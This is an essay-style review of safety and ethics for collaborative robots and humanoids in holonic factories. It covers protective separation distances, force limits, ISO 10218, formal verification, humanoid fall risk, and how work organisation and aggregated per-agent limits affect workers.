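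The main attraction of limits is that engineers can test them. To check a limit on force, an engineer presses the arm against a sensor and reads the measurement. Nobody can check a judgement about strain and lateness this way, because people disagree about the right answer. Engineers can also estimate how often a protective device will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Siemens emergency stop. The parts that detect the pressed button and evaluate the signal have an expected rate of about six dangerous failures in a billion hours. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's language model missed about a third of the unacceptable tasks, though its job was much harder than detecting a pressed button. People who favour limits would take that difficulty as a reason not to give a machine the job.

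Limits also have one advantage in a holonic factory, which is that a safety filter sits between the holon and the motors and checks only the final command. An engineer can therefore show that the arm never exceeds a certain speed without analysing how order holons negotiate, learn and change their routes. The filter would also contain some of the sabotage that worried Vanderelst and Winfield. If someone reversed a cobot's scoring rule, the cobot might hand over the wrong part, but it could not hit anyone hard unless the intruder had also tampered with the filter.

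### Safe machines or moral machines

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, give the philosophical version of this view. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons about right and wrong without a person's input at the time, and that goes beyond questions of safety. They examine six reasons for building one and find all of them weak.

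One roboticist argued that any robot whose action or inaction might cause harm needs moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that every industrial robot would then have to be a moral agent, as would a kettle if harm includes leaking personal data. Lawnmowers and lifts can also hurt people, and designers have dealt with that by adding a guard or a door sensor, or by restricting where people use the machine.

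They also distinguish between working in a morally serious setting and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but the human operator decides what to do. A cobot could work the same way, reporting that a worker's grip is failing and leaving someone else to decide how fast she should work.

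Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the settings in which robots operate if they are too complex for anyone to predict. Nobody can foresee AlphaGo's next move, but it does no harm because it can only play the board game Go. This advice is easier to follow in a factory than on a street. The international standard for robot cells, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), assumes a workplace that is closed to the public and where everyone near the robot is a working adult. But manufacturers adopt holonic control because they expect the jobs and machines to keep changing, which limits how narrow they can make the setting.

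They conclude that there should be a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They would call a safe robot "safe" rather than "moral", because calling it "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who disagree with one another. Winfield, who built the robot that dithered between two people, accepts that moral machines are not inevitable and is sceptical about using them in the real world. But he thought a moratorium premature because nobody had started commercial development. Susan and Michael Anderson object that ethics also means doing the best thing available, which may involve some harm. A robot minding a small child might rightly push the child over to keep them from running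 in front of a car. Byford worries that a machine with only safety features will do nothing in a situation its programmers left out.

Poulsen offers a compromise in which machines make ethical choices only within safe limits. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, to preserve their independence, but locks the controls when the user is about to hit someone.

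Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, call the choice between safety and morality a false dichotomy. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but argue that safety is not enough when inaction would allow harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, or when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Each case has a counterpart in the factory. A worker may collapse when a robot could raise the alarm, two tired people may share one cobot, or a worker may want to keep up her pace even though slowing down would be better for her shoulder.

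Their argument, however, applies only where passing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Their favourite example, a self-driving car about to crash, clearly meets that condition, but a cobot that might ease off over the next hour does not, because there is time to ask the worker. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore have a better case in most of a factory's day than they do on the road, and a weaker one in an emergency. Both sides want the limits, and the 2021 ethical controller also has a safety filter, so the dispute is about what, if anything, engineers should add on top.

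### Keeping a distance

One way to limit a robot is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how far away the nearest person is, and the robot must always be able to stop before the two meet. The required gap is the protective separation distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

ISO published the method in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 standard moved it into a binding annex. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines the terms. Suppose a person and the robot are moving towards each other, the person walking at 1.6 metres per second and the robot travelling at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

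| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking, if it slows evenly | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Margins for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
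| S_p | Total | 1.09 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking. If the engineer cannot assume that the robot slows at a steady rate, and instead assumes it travels at full speed for the whole 0.3 seconds, the total rises to 1.24 metres.

The same relation also gives a speed limit for any distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves it for the robot's highest safe speed:

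v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T_r is the reaction time, S is the current distance and C is the sum of the margins. With the numbers above, the robot may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.09 metres away and at about 0.65 metres per second when they are 0.80 metres away. At 0.36 metres it has to stand still.

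Simpler systems use zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed when both are clear, slows in proportion as someone crosses the warning field, and stops if they enter the protective field. Generous zones take up floor space and production time. The paper therefore proposes recording where people stand and walk, then suggesting new zones and comparing them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space.

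A more refined safety filter uses a control barrier function. An engineer defines a quantity h that is positive while the situation is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the predicted gap minus the smallest gap allowed. The filter then accepts a command only if dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. This allows h to fall more slowly as it nears zero, so the robot can approach the limit but not cross it. When the holon requests a forbidden movement, the filter typically substitutes the nearest permitted one. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) bases h on the smallest gap predicted during the whole braking manoeuvre, because the gap may keep shrinking after the brakes come on.

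All of this depends on the input values. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes that a person moves at 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace is small, and that the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second. With even braking, its figures give a protective distance of only about 35 centimetres. That may be enough for someone working at a table, but not for someone who trips and falls towards the robot.

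The numbers in the formula can also change over time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case with slower reactions and wider margins, in which the required distance is 1.90 metres, so a person 2 metres away has 10 centimetres to spare. But heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor can lengthen the reaction or the braking. In the paper's example of worse conditions, the same 2 metres is about 86 centimetres too short, even though the formula is the same and the engineer checked it correctly on the first day.

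### When contact is allowed

A cobot that has to stop 36 centimetres from a person cannot easily hand them a housing. For close work, engineers use power and force limiting, which lets the moving robot touch a person as long as the contact stays below a threshold for pain or injury.

A collision transfers energy to the body, which gives way a little like a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* turns the force limit into another cap on speed:

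v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the largest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For example, with a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and masses of 10 and 40 kilograms (illustrative values, not ISO's limits), the robot may move at up to about 0.34 metres per second. If its moving mass doubles to 20 kilograms, the maximum speed falls to about 0.26 metres per second.

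Engineers limit pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact, as well as force, because the same push does more damage through a screwdriver tip than through a padded palm. The limits need to be lower when the robot clamps a hand against a table (quasi-static contact) than when it knocks a hand that can move away (transient contact), because the clamping force may last until someone frees the hand.

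The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, brought these methods into its main text. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition, which did not address collaborative robots. The 2016 specification did, and the new edition incorporates most of it. The annex on separation distance is binding, while the annexes on contact limits and how to check them are formally guidance.

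ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. The change is sensible because a low-force arm may be safe beside a person when it holds a padded gripper but not when it holds a blade, so a manufacturer cannot certify the arm once for all uses. In a holonic factory, the application can change several times a day, since an order holon may send the arm a different job.

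The revision also changes how reliable the protection must be. Engineers grade a safety function from performance level a, the lowest, to e. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, by the safety sensor maker SICK, the old text often required level d for every function, while the new one sets each function's level by its risk. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, describes a new class for very weak robots, which usually need only level b. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements, since a limit gives little protection if someone can change it over the network, and extends the risk assessment for the robot itself to foreseeable misuse. European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027, according to the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

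These changes make the rules fit each workplace better, but they also give more weight to whoever assesses the risk. That person decides which misuse is foreseeable and how bad an injury would be. A proven limit still starts with a human judgement, but other people can inspect that judgement before the robot moves.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification aims to cover every situation that can arise within a mathematical model of a system, while tests cover only the situations that someone tries. A common tool is a model checker, a program that takes a description of the system's possible states and the steps between them, then explores every state the system can reach. If a state breaks a stated rule, the checker reports the steps that led to it.

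A simple example is Van Brussel and Valckenaers's case of two wheelchairs entering a narrow corridor. Each can be in front of the corridor, inside it or past it, which gives nine combinations. A model checker would soon find the one in which both are inside and neither can continue. If a corridor holon assigns time slots, that combination becomes unreachable, and the checker would confirm this by going through the others.

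Engineers can examine an agent's choices in the same way. In 2016 Dennis and colleagues gave a program an ethical policy that ranks principles by how serious it is to break each one. They used a model checker to show that the program chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

That last condition matters because if a sensor misses a worker, the program has no belief about her, and moving the arm through the place where she is standing may count as an ethical plan. The proof also takes the policy as given, even if a factory has ranked avoiding late orders above preventing sore wrists.

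For holonic control, Derigent and colleagues propose building generic models of holonic systems, generating the control code from them automatically, and proving that the result behaves as required. Automatic generation matters because a proof about a model does not rule out mistakes a programmer makes when writing the program by hand.

An obvious difficulty is the number of possible states. Sadik and Urban's worker holon has three statuses, so ten such holons have 59,049 possible combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion, without counting bookings or positions. Model checkers can skip many combinations that make no difference, but a real factory has far more to describe than this example.

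Changes that happen while the factory is running are harder to deal with. Derigent and colleagues expect holons to learn from experience and adjust their goals, and they count it as a strength that a holon can join or leave with very little outside intervention. But a proof about the existing holons does not cover one that joins later. If a correctly programmed new holon brings a heavier workpiece, the robot from the earlier example might need 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3, which would increase the protective distance from 1.09 to 1.51 metres. Unless someone updates the stopping time, the filter will enforce the old distance even though its logic is correct.

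A designer could require a new proof whenever a holon joins, or admit only holons whose properties someone has already checked. Either way, the factory gives up some of the openness that made holonic control attractive. The designer could also have the system check the proof's assumptions during operation, for example by measuring the robot's stopping time, and slow the robot when they no longer hold.

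Whether the filter's guarantee holds also depends on which component learns. An order holon can learn a new way to bargain without affecting the guarantee, because the filter treats every command alike. But the guarantee may fail if the camera system that detects people learns, because the filter depends on that system's output.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

For most of these limits, the last resort is to stop the robot and, if necessary, cut its power. A fixed arm then comes to rest, but a two-legged robot that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

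Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. They put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres and had it pick up and put down a one-inch cube. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to halt. The robot also had to stand still if the connection failed, and it could not restart until a person confirmed it was safe.

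Engineers can use established methods to rate most of this chain, up to the point where the command leaves the controller. In the Siemens emergency stop with the excellent failure rate, the last part is a pair of switches that cut the power. The humanoid instead depends on its own balancing program to bring it to a steady stand, perhaps starting on one foot. Nobody has a failure rate for that program, and it runs on a computer without a safety rating, so Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system meets any safety level. They mention another approach, a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it no longer can. The network's prediction is useful, but it is only a probability, and certification requires a guarantee.

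In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) also wants the robot to act before a fall becomes unavoidable. He collected 126 events from 48 publications, 15 industrial reports and 63 online videos, and found 241 precursors, or warning signs such as a slipping foot or a shaky grip. Falls onto a person were the most common of twelve types of accident, with 18 cases (14.3%), followed by blows from an arm or torso (11.9%). These percentages are shares of the collected events and don't measure how often humanoids fall on people at work. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more precursors overlapped within roughly a second.

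Wen estimates the probability of an accident as

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

where m is the number of different types of precursor and q is how often precursors have occurred within a short window. He sets a = 1.6, b = 2 and c = 1.2. In his example a foot slips slightly, the torso jerks half a second later, and then the centre of mass drifts sideways. The estimate rises from 0.12 to 0.46 to 0.81. He calls 1 − P "trust", though it is the robot's confidence in its own stability and has nothing to do with what a worker believes. When this value drops below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, spreads its arms and stiffens its joints.

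It prevented the fall, but only in a simulation, and Wen claims no experimental validation. The formula also limits P to 0.17 when there is only one type of precursor, however many times the foot slips, and to 0.5 when there are two. The robot therefore takes no protective action until it has detected three different types. The events in Wen's collection had fewer than two precursors each on average, so the rule would probably have missed many of them. The collection omits slips after which nothing happened, and without those nobody can say how likely an accident is after a slip. Other settings might help, and Wen presents the work as a foundation rather than a finished system.

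Companies are already developing robots to work near people without waiting for the theory. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the barriers its earlier models needed. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby, stops or sits down if necessary, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Sitting down reduces how far it could fall. According to the same report, humanoids with legs are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

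Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. This experience is useful, but Agility's earlier models worked behind barriers, and the total is small by the standards of safety engineering. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in those hours, engineers could conclude from statistics alone only that such failures probably occur less than once in about 22,000 hours. The Siemens figure for detecting and evaluating an emergency stop was one in 170 million. Engineers cannot close that gap by running robots for a few more years, so certification relies on analysing the components, and a balancing program that nobody knows how to analyse is a serious obstacle.

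ISO's robotics committee has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues still found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. In October, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that the rules for humanoids without fences were far from ready, although he expected such robots within 18 months. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does not fill the gap, because it excludes the hazards of a robot moving on a mobile platform.

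### Injuries without a collision

Even if engineers solve all of this and no robot ever hits or falls on anyone, a worker may still collapse beside one. A safety filter can only block or change commands, so it will not call a medic. Engineers can write duties as well as prohibitions, for example that the system must raise the alarm if someone lies motionless for ten seconds, and a model checker can establish that the program will do so. Such duties would cover several of the emergencies on Trentesaux and Karnouskos's list, but not an emergency that nobody thought of, which is where Byford's objection is strongest.

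Filters also miss unfairness. Each one checks the commands to a single machine, so every command may be within bounds even when the order holons send the heaviest jobs to the same bench all week. The 2025 standard also doesn't cover noise, which Trentesaux and Karnouskos wanted factories to limit for well-being.

Limits on speed and force don't stop strain from building up in a worker who has been handling housings for seven hours, because each limit applies to a single movement or contact and the strain builds up over hundreds. A cobot could hand her a housing every 20 seconds, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, without exceeding either limit. An engineer could add a cap on housings per hour, and a filter could enforce it as easily as a cap on speed. But the right cap can't be measured with a force sensor. The worker, her colleagues and whoever promised the customer a delivery date would have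 to agree on it.

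## The view that ethics lies in how the work is organised

A cobot that passes a worker one housing every 20 seconds passes her 180 an hour. If it slows to one every 25 seconds for the last hour of her shift because she is tired, she fits 144, and the order is 36 housings short. Making up the difference at full pace would take 12 minutes. She can therefore have an easier hour only if someone will hold the lorry for 12 minutes, pay a colleague to stay on, or tell the customer that 36 housings will arrive tomorrow. An ethical controller cannot arrange any of this unless a manager has given it the authority, and a safety filter plays no part in these decisions.

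By the time a cobot's holon has a choice to make, managers and designers have already set the cycle time, the number of people on the shift and the distance between workers. They have also decided whether the job still uses the skills a worker trained for and whether to ask her opinion. People who hold the third view believe that most of the harm automation does to workers comes from such decisions, and that it occurs even when every machine works as intended and nobody gets hit.

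A second argument would hold even if the cobot's controller always slowed the parts at the right moment and by the right amount. The worker would have an easier hour, but a machine would have changed her pace without anyone asking her. *Engineering Dignity* (2026) treats physical safety as only one part of the ethical problem. The other part is whether the person beside the robot can still feel capable, recognised and in control of what they do. A more accurate fatigue model would do little to preserve those feelings.

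### Harm on a normal day

In *Industrial robot ethics* (2017), Fletcher and Webb describe how removing the fences around industrial robots can leave workers anxious. For decades, workers learned from fences, training and safety notices that the robots were dangerous and that they should keep away. Employers now ask the same people to work within the robots' reach. The new arrangement may well be safer than the fence, but workers may still be afraid, and Fletcher and Webb count that anxiety as a harm. They also note that researchers had set acceptable levels of impact for collisions without finding out much about how workers felt about being hit.

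They also want employers to win people's trust with facts about the robot's reliability and risks, so that each worker can make an informed choice about the new role. They advise against forcing anyone to work with a system they distrust, partly because anxiety contributes to illness, which also harms the employer. They raise the less obvious case of a worker who is happy to work with the robot but does not want to lose skills built up over years, which a limit on force would not protect. Their last concern is the data that such systems collect about workers, sometimes covertly.

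Fletcher and Webb anticipated problems but offered no experiment or interviews to show how common these are. In *Ethical Aspects of Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Work Settings*, van Wynsberghe, Ley and Roeser (2022) reviewed issues ethicists had already discussed, including job loss, users' involvement in design and coerced acceptance of robots. They added several more, including the effects of limited movement, the experience of working beside one's own replacement, and the inability to challenge a computer's decisions.

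The last of these fits a holonic factory closely. In Sadik and Urban's cell, the worker's holon accepts each job on her behalf. If a job is wrong for her that day, she has to find a person to tell, and that person has to work out which order holon booked it.

### What people in factories report

Callari, Vecellio Segate and colleagues spent a year consulting 30 European ethics specialists for *An ethical framework for human-robot collaboration for the future people-centric manufacturing* (2024). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds (here three) and refine their views as they go. Their framework starts with the person and the robot on the shop floor and extends to how companies and societies govern the technology. Ethics specialists are a sensible group to ask which questions matter, but they are less able to describe what the job is like several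 hours into a shift.

For a second study, reported in *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing* (2025), Callari, Curzi and Lohse interviewed 39 people for at least an hour each and spent two hours observing a car plant. Companies usually began by replacing a person on a task with a cobot. Sometimes this clearly helped. One manufacturer gave a robot the job of dipping units into molten solder, which people had done by hand. Another used cobots for drilling that had kept people on their knees or reaching overhead.

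But the head of an association of small firms told the researchers that the benefits of better ergonomics are hard to measure in a business case. This is some of the best evidence for the organisational view, because a company can decide against protecting workers' shoulders on grounds of cost years before any agent weighs the strain on a worker against a late order.

Callari and colleagues found that companies varied in how much they involved workers in design. Some asked employees how to reorganise a process, while others seemed to involve them only in adjustments after the robot was in place, when the layout and cycle time are probably expensive to change. A trade union official pointed out that the second group was missing what workers know about their tasks, some of which may not be apparent to an engineer.

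Many interviewees were optimistic about skill, expecting operators to learn how the robots work, correct faults and oversee whole processes. A few worried about a split in which the repetitive jobs go to less skilled or more vulnerable workers. However, five of the 39 interviewees worked for cobot manufacturers, one was a union official and none had the job title of operator, so the optimism comes mostly from people who buy, install, study or sell the robots.

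Other researchers have studied workplaces directly. *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work* draws on interviews at a Swedish mechanical workshop, a university laboratory and the restaurants of an amusement park. It interprets them using the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of interaction rituals, which holds that people build solidarity through repeated encounters with a shared focus. If the theory is right, putting a robot between two colleagues weakens their solidarity even when it saves them both effort. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Ethical AI-Enabled Human-Robot Interaction in Manufacturing* reports physical strain and airborne dust among the main problems. It also found that workers accepted the robots partly because of open communication and training, and partly because they had to use them. By Lee and See's distinction, compulsory use is reliance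 and gives an employer little evidence of trust.

None of these studies compares the harm from pace, isolation or lost skill with the harm from collisions. Callari and colleagues note a lack of evidence about the psychological effects of working with robots, and Skavron, Alce and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot collaboration at work*, call the psychological, social and ethical side under-explored. The claim that organisation causes *most* of the harm is therefore an inference rather than a measured result. It is plausible because the pace of a line affects everyone on every shift, while collisions are rare.

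### Sharing the work and the authority

Human-machine cooperation is a design method that applies this view. Designers start from what people can and cannot do, and divide decisions between people and machines before building the system. Trentesaux and Millot suggest sorting decisions by time scale into strategic, tactical and operational ones, then choosing a level of automation to suit the situation. At a low level, the program proposes and a person decides. At a higher level, the program acts unless a person objects in time. At a still higher level, it acts and reports afterwards.

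In the tired worker's factory, accepting a rush order is a strategic decision, setting tonight's schedule is a tactical one, and handing over the next housing is an operational one. A designer might leave decisions about rush orders to people, let the holons draft the schedule for a supervisor to approve, and automate the handover while giving the worker a way to pause it.

In *Role of digital technologies to enhance the human integration*, Piardi, Leitão and colleagues (2024) divide the people in an automated factory into operators, who deal with the production process, and managers, who deal with the plan.

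| Phase of a decision | Operator | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor machines and notice malfunctions | Spot anomalies and trends early, follow performance figures |
| Determine | Choose an operation, identify causes, adapt to changed conditions | Diagnose, predict, schedule, plan and analyse risks |
| Develop | Process, assemble, transport, inspect or maintain | Launch schedules and dispatching plans |
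| Describe | Record conditions and actions, add comments | Record decisions, explain problems and deviations |

The tired worker is an operator, so she may adapt to changed conditions, but the manager controls the schedule. A factory could follow this division of roles exactly and still give her no way to question the deadline except by adding a comment afterwards.

A person with the authority can redirect holons without commanding each one, by changing information that order holons already use, such as a due date or a worker's availability. If a manager moves the due date from six o'clock to eight, the order holon ranks its routes again and may cancel its booking for the worker's last hour. If the worker could enter in her own holon that she will take a part every 25 seconds, it would answer the next what-if queries with later finishing times, and the order holons would adjust their plans.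 This is an advantage of holonic control over a fixed schedule, but the orders may move to the next bench, so somebody has to watch where the work goes.

*Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles* (Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues, 2017) presents an assistance system that helps operators cooperate with self-organising machines. The experiments tested whether the system improved the joint performance of people and machines and whether operators found it acceptable, and the paper reports advantages for the approach. These measures suit the concern that operators cannot follow what autonomous machines are doing, but a system can do well on both and still give operators no say over the pace of work.

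*Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems*, the conference paper that preceded this work, describes people stepping in to change the production plan when the machines need assistance. The same interface might also help the tired worker when she is the one who needs assistance, provided that a designer includes this function and a manager lets her use it.

### Industry 5.0 and the holonic designs

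The European Commission took up this concern in 2021 with its "Industry 5.0" programme, which asks industry to become human-centric, sustainable and resilient. The programme responds to Industry 4.0, the earlier drive to connect and automate factories. Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre (2026), in *Defining Human-centredness*, quote the Commission's explanation that a human-centric approach "puts core human needs and interests at the heart of the production process". The programme sets out a vision that factories are not required to follow. Merchán-Cruz, Gabelaia and colleagues (2025), in *Trust by Design*, observe that the traditional drive for productivity often overshadows such goals, and they propose measuring success by workers' well-being as well as by throughput and profit.

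Researchers often use the term "human-centred" without defining it. Mattsson and colleagues searched for papers in which this or a similar term appears within ten words of "define" or "definition". Although such a search should favour papers that define the term, 60 of the 72 they reviewed contained no definition. They propose defining human-centredness as an approach to introducing interactive or collaborative technology that supports or enhances human capabilities, with usability analysis, repeated design and evaluation, and ethical considerations.

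A cobot that lets a worker fit 200 housings an hour instead of 180 arguably enhances her capabilities, so a faster line could satisfy much of this definition. Mattsson and colleagues add more demanding practical advice. They say operators should take part in design, implementation and evaluation, and the project team should include maintenance staff, managers and human resources as well as engineers.

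*Alignment of ADACOR Holonic Architecture with RAMI4.0 and Industry 5.0 Principles* (Leitão and Barbosa, 2025) compares a well-known holonic design with the Commission's aims. In ADACOR, which is about twenty years old, a supervisor holon offers a schedule that the others may reject, much like a staff holon in PROSA. When a machine breaks down, a warning spreads from holon to holon. For a time, typically a short one, the holons it reaches ignore the supervisor's advice and work out a recovery among themselves.

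An ADACOR resource holon can represent an operator. In principle, if the holon passed on a worker's refusal, the schedule would have to change, which is not possible on a conveyor belt. But Leitão and Barbosa acknowledge that ADACOR does not cover interaction between agents and humans, so nothing connects the holon's freedom to reject a schedule with the worker's. A manager who steers the factory only through the supervisor holon also loses that influence during a breakdown, when the system enters its recovery phase and people are most likely to be under pressure.

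Leitão and Barbosa cite a Volkswagen plant where a system based on ADACOR's principles reduced the number of defective cars by 10% and inspection time by 50%. They give no comparable figure for the people on the line, which also suggests something about priorities. To close the gap, they propose better interfaces for operators and managers, and digital twins of workers, though the twins have ethical problems of their own.

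Valette (2022), in *Toward an anthropocentric approach for intelligent manufacturing systems' control architectures*, considers people earlier in the design. He observes that such systems are still rare in industry and suggests that poor acceptability to humans may be one reason. His framework links holons through relationships like those in human societies, such as ownership, dependence and rank. A designer who uses it must specify whether an order holon commands a worker's holon or only depends on it, which other designs can leave vague.

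Valette applied the framework to an emulation of a test-bed factory under three kinds of control (reactive, consensus and negotiation) and counted the relationships formed and the messages exchanged. The counts indicate that the framework can describe a running system. Only a trial with workers could show whether they would accept such a system more readily. Modelling a factory on human society also does not guarantee that it will be humane, since many bosses in human societies treat workers badly.

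### Who set the deadline?

Somebody chose the deadline that the tired worker is under pressure to meet. Perhaps a salesperson promised the date to win the order, and a planner typed it into the system. The order holon received only a number and a priority. It has no information about whether a hospital is waiting for the goods or the planner picked that evening because the form required a date.

The person who does know may have gone home, so a factory could let the team leader on each shift release, say, 15 minutes of production without asking anyone. That would cover the 36 missing housings. A team leader with no power over the deadline can offer the worker little except sympathy. Curzi, Callari and Lohse (2026) argue from a case study that middle managers actively shape how a company adopts cobots, although scholars have long regarded them as "morally muted".

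Trentesaux and Caillaud, in *Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0* (2020), say that a monitoring system should never overload a supervisor with requests or ask for a reaction without making sure the supervisor understands the situation. An alert to that team leader that read only "operator fatigued" would fail the second requirement. A better one would add how late the order would be, who else is free and how long they have been working.

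The remaining question is whether the worker agreed to the rules. She and her colleagues might have agreed with the company that anyone can work at the slower pace for an hour per shift without giving a reason, and that the missing work goes to a spare colleague or waits until tomorrow, but never goes to the next bench. They could also decide who learns that she is tired. Engineers have not settled this. Trentesaux and Caillaud list never disclosing operators' performance as an ethical requirement for a monitoring system, but a year later Trentesaux and Karnouskos wanted the cobot to tell managers when an operator was tired. The two positions are compatible if fatigue does not count as performance, but that distinction may not matter to a worker whose contract is up for renewal.

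Agreement also has weaknesses. A temporary worker who joined after the agreement was made had no part in it. A majority may prefer a fast pace because it brings a bonus, and an individual may agree because she fears what will happen if she refuses, which is the coerced acceptance on van Wynsberghe and colleagues' list. In *The Ethics of Developing, Implementing, and Using Advanced Warehouse Technologies*, Hosseini, Nyholm and Le Blanc (2024) conclude that designers need moral theory as well as the views of the people affected. For the housings, this would mean that some paces are too fast even if the workers vote for them.

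### The unforeseen second

The main objection to the organisational view is that participation in design does not settle what an agent should do in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Suppose the tired worker stumbles as the cobot swings a housing towards her, and she grabs its arm to steady herself. The arm could hold still and take her weight, or it could back away from the contact and let her fall. She and her colleagues never discussed this. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues recommend that a human confirm critical actions, but there is no time for that, so the arm's program will determine what it does in the next half-second. In a holonic factory, where jobs and machines keep changing, every round of consultation will probably miss something.

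Defenders of the view can reply that people need not foresee an event to decide what should happen when no rule fits. A crew that never imagined the stumble could still agree that an arm in unexpected contact with a person should hold its position, that nobody should lose pay for the stoppage, and that a named person should review the incident with the crew the next morning, so that it is no longer unforeseen if it happens again. The 2021 ethical controller also records unfamiliar cases, but it sends them to designers, who may know less about the bench than the people working at it.

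They can also point out that organisation affects how often such moments occur. A worker with some slack in her schedule is probably less likely to stumble. Much of what engineers present as a dilemma for the cobot develops well before the cobot has to act. The worker's fatigue built up over seven hours, and somebody could have asked how she was during that time.

The reply works well for fatigue but less well for the stumble. The robot arm should hold still by default when the worker needs it for support, but not when it has pinned her hand against the fixture. It needs sensors and a program to distinguish these cases in half a second, and somebody has to write and test that program before the shift begins. The crew can help choose how the arm responds in each case and can insist on changes after a bad incident, but the machine has to respond without them in that half-second.

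## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved factory

An arm that responds well when a worker stumbles may be one of dozens of machines in a holonic factory, each with its own program and a partial view of the factory. If engineers made every machine behave well, through ethical controllers, proven limits or agreements with the crew, would the factory as a whole treat people well?

Trentesaux and Karnouskos expect that well-behaved agents would mostly make a well-behaved factory, but write that this "can not be guaranteed". They want someone to observe and judge the whole system's behaviour instead of relying on its parts to comply. They also raise the reverse question, whether a factory can still behave ethically when some of its parts have broken down or an intruder has tampered with them. They answer neither question. Their 2021 controller makes decisions centrally for a single system,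 and they leave systems with several controllers to later work. Each controller in such a system would have only part of the data, one controller's decision would change the figures another was using, and the best choice for each might not be the best for all together.

### Sixty handovers an hour

In a hypothetical factory, three cobots hand heavy pump casings to a worker who packs them. She and her colleagues have agreed with the company that nobody should lift more than 30 an hour, and an engineer has put that limit into each cobot's safety filter. Each cobot's holon has its own order to finish and plans 20 handovers an hour, so every cobot stays within the limit but the worker receives 60 casings an hour.

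Every filter has worked and every holon has followed its rules, so an inspector who tested the cobots one at a time would pass all of them. This is myopia again, because each holon has no record of the other two. Three separate limits of 30 casings an hour only cap her total at 90, and a fourth cobot would raise that to 120.

Good holons don't guarantee a good holarchy unless each limit applies to something that one holon controls alone. For example, if every holon keeps its own arm to one metre per second or less, no arm in the factory exceeds that speed. But even when every holon behaves well, the factory can exceed limits on things that add up across holons, such as lifts, noise or the share of unpleasant jobs that one bench receives, and these include much of what wears people out.

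An engineer could give each cobot a third of the limit, or ten handovers an hour. But if two cobots had no work, the third could still hand over only ten casings an hour while its order ran late. If a fourth cobot joined, the total would go back up to 40.

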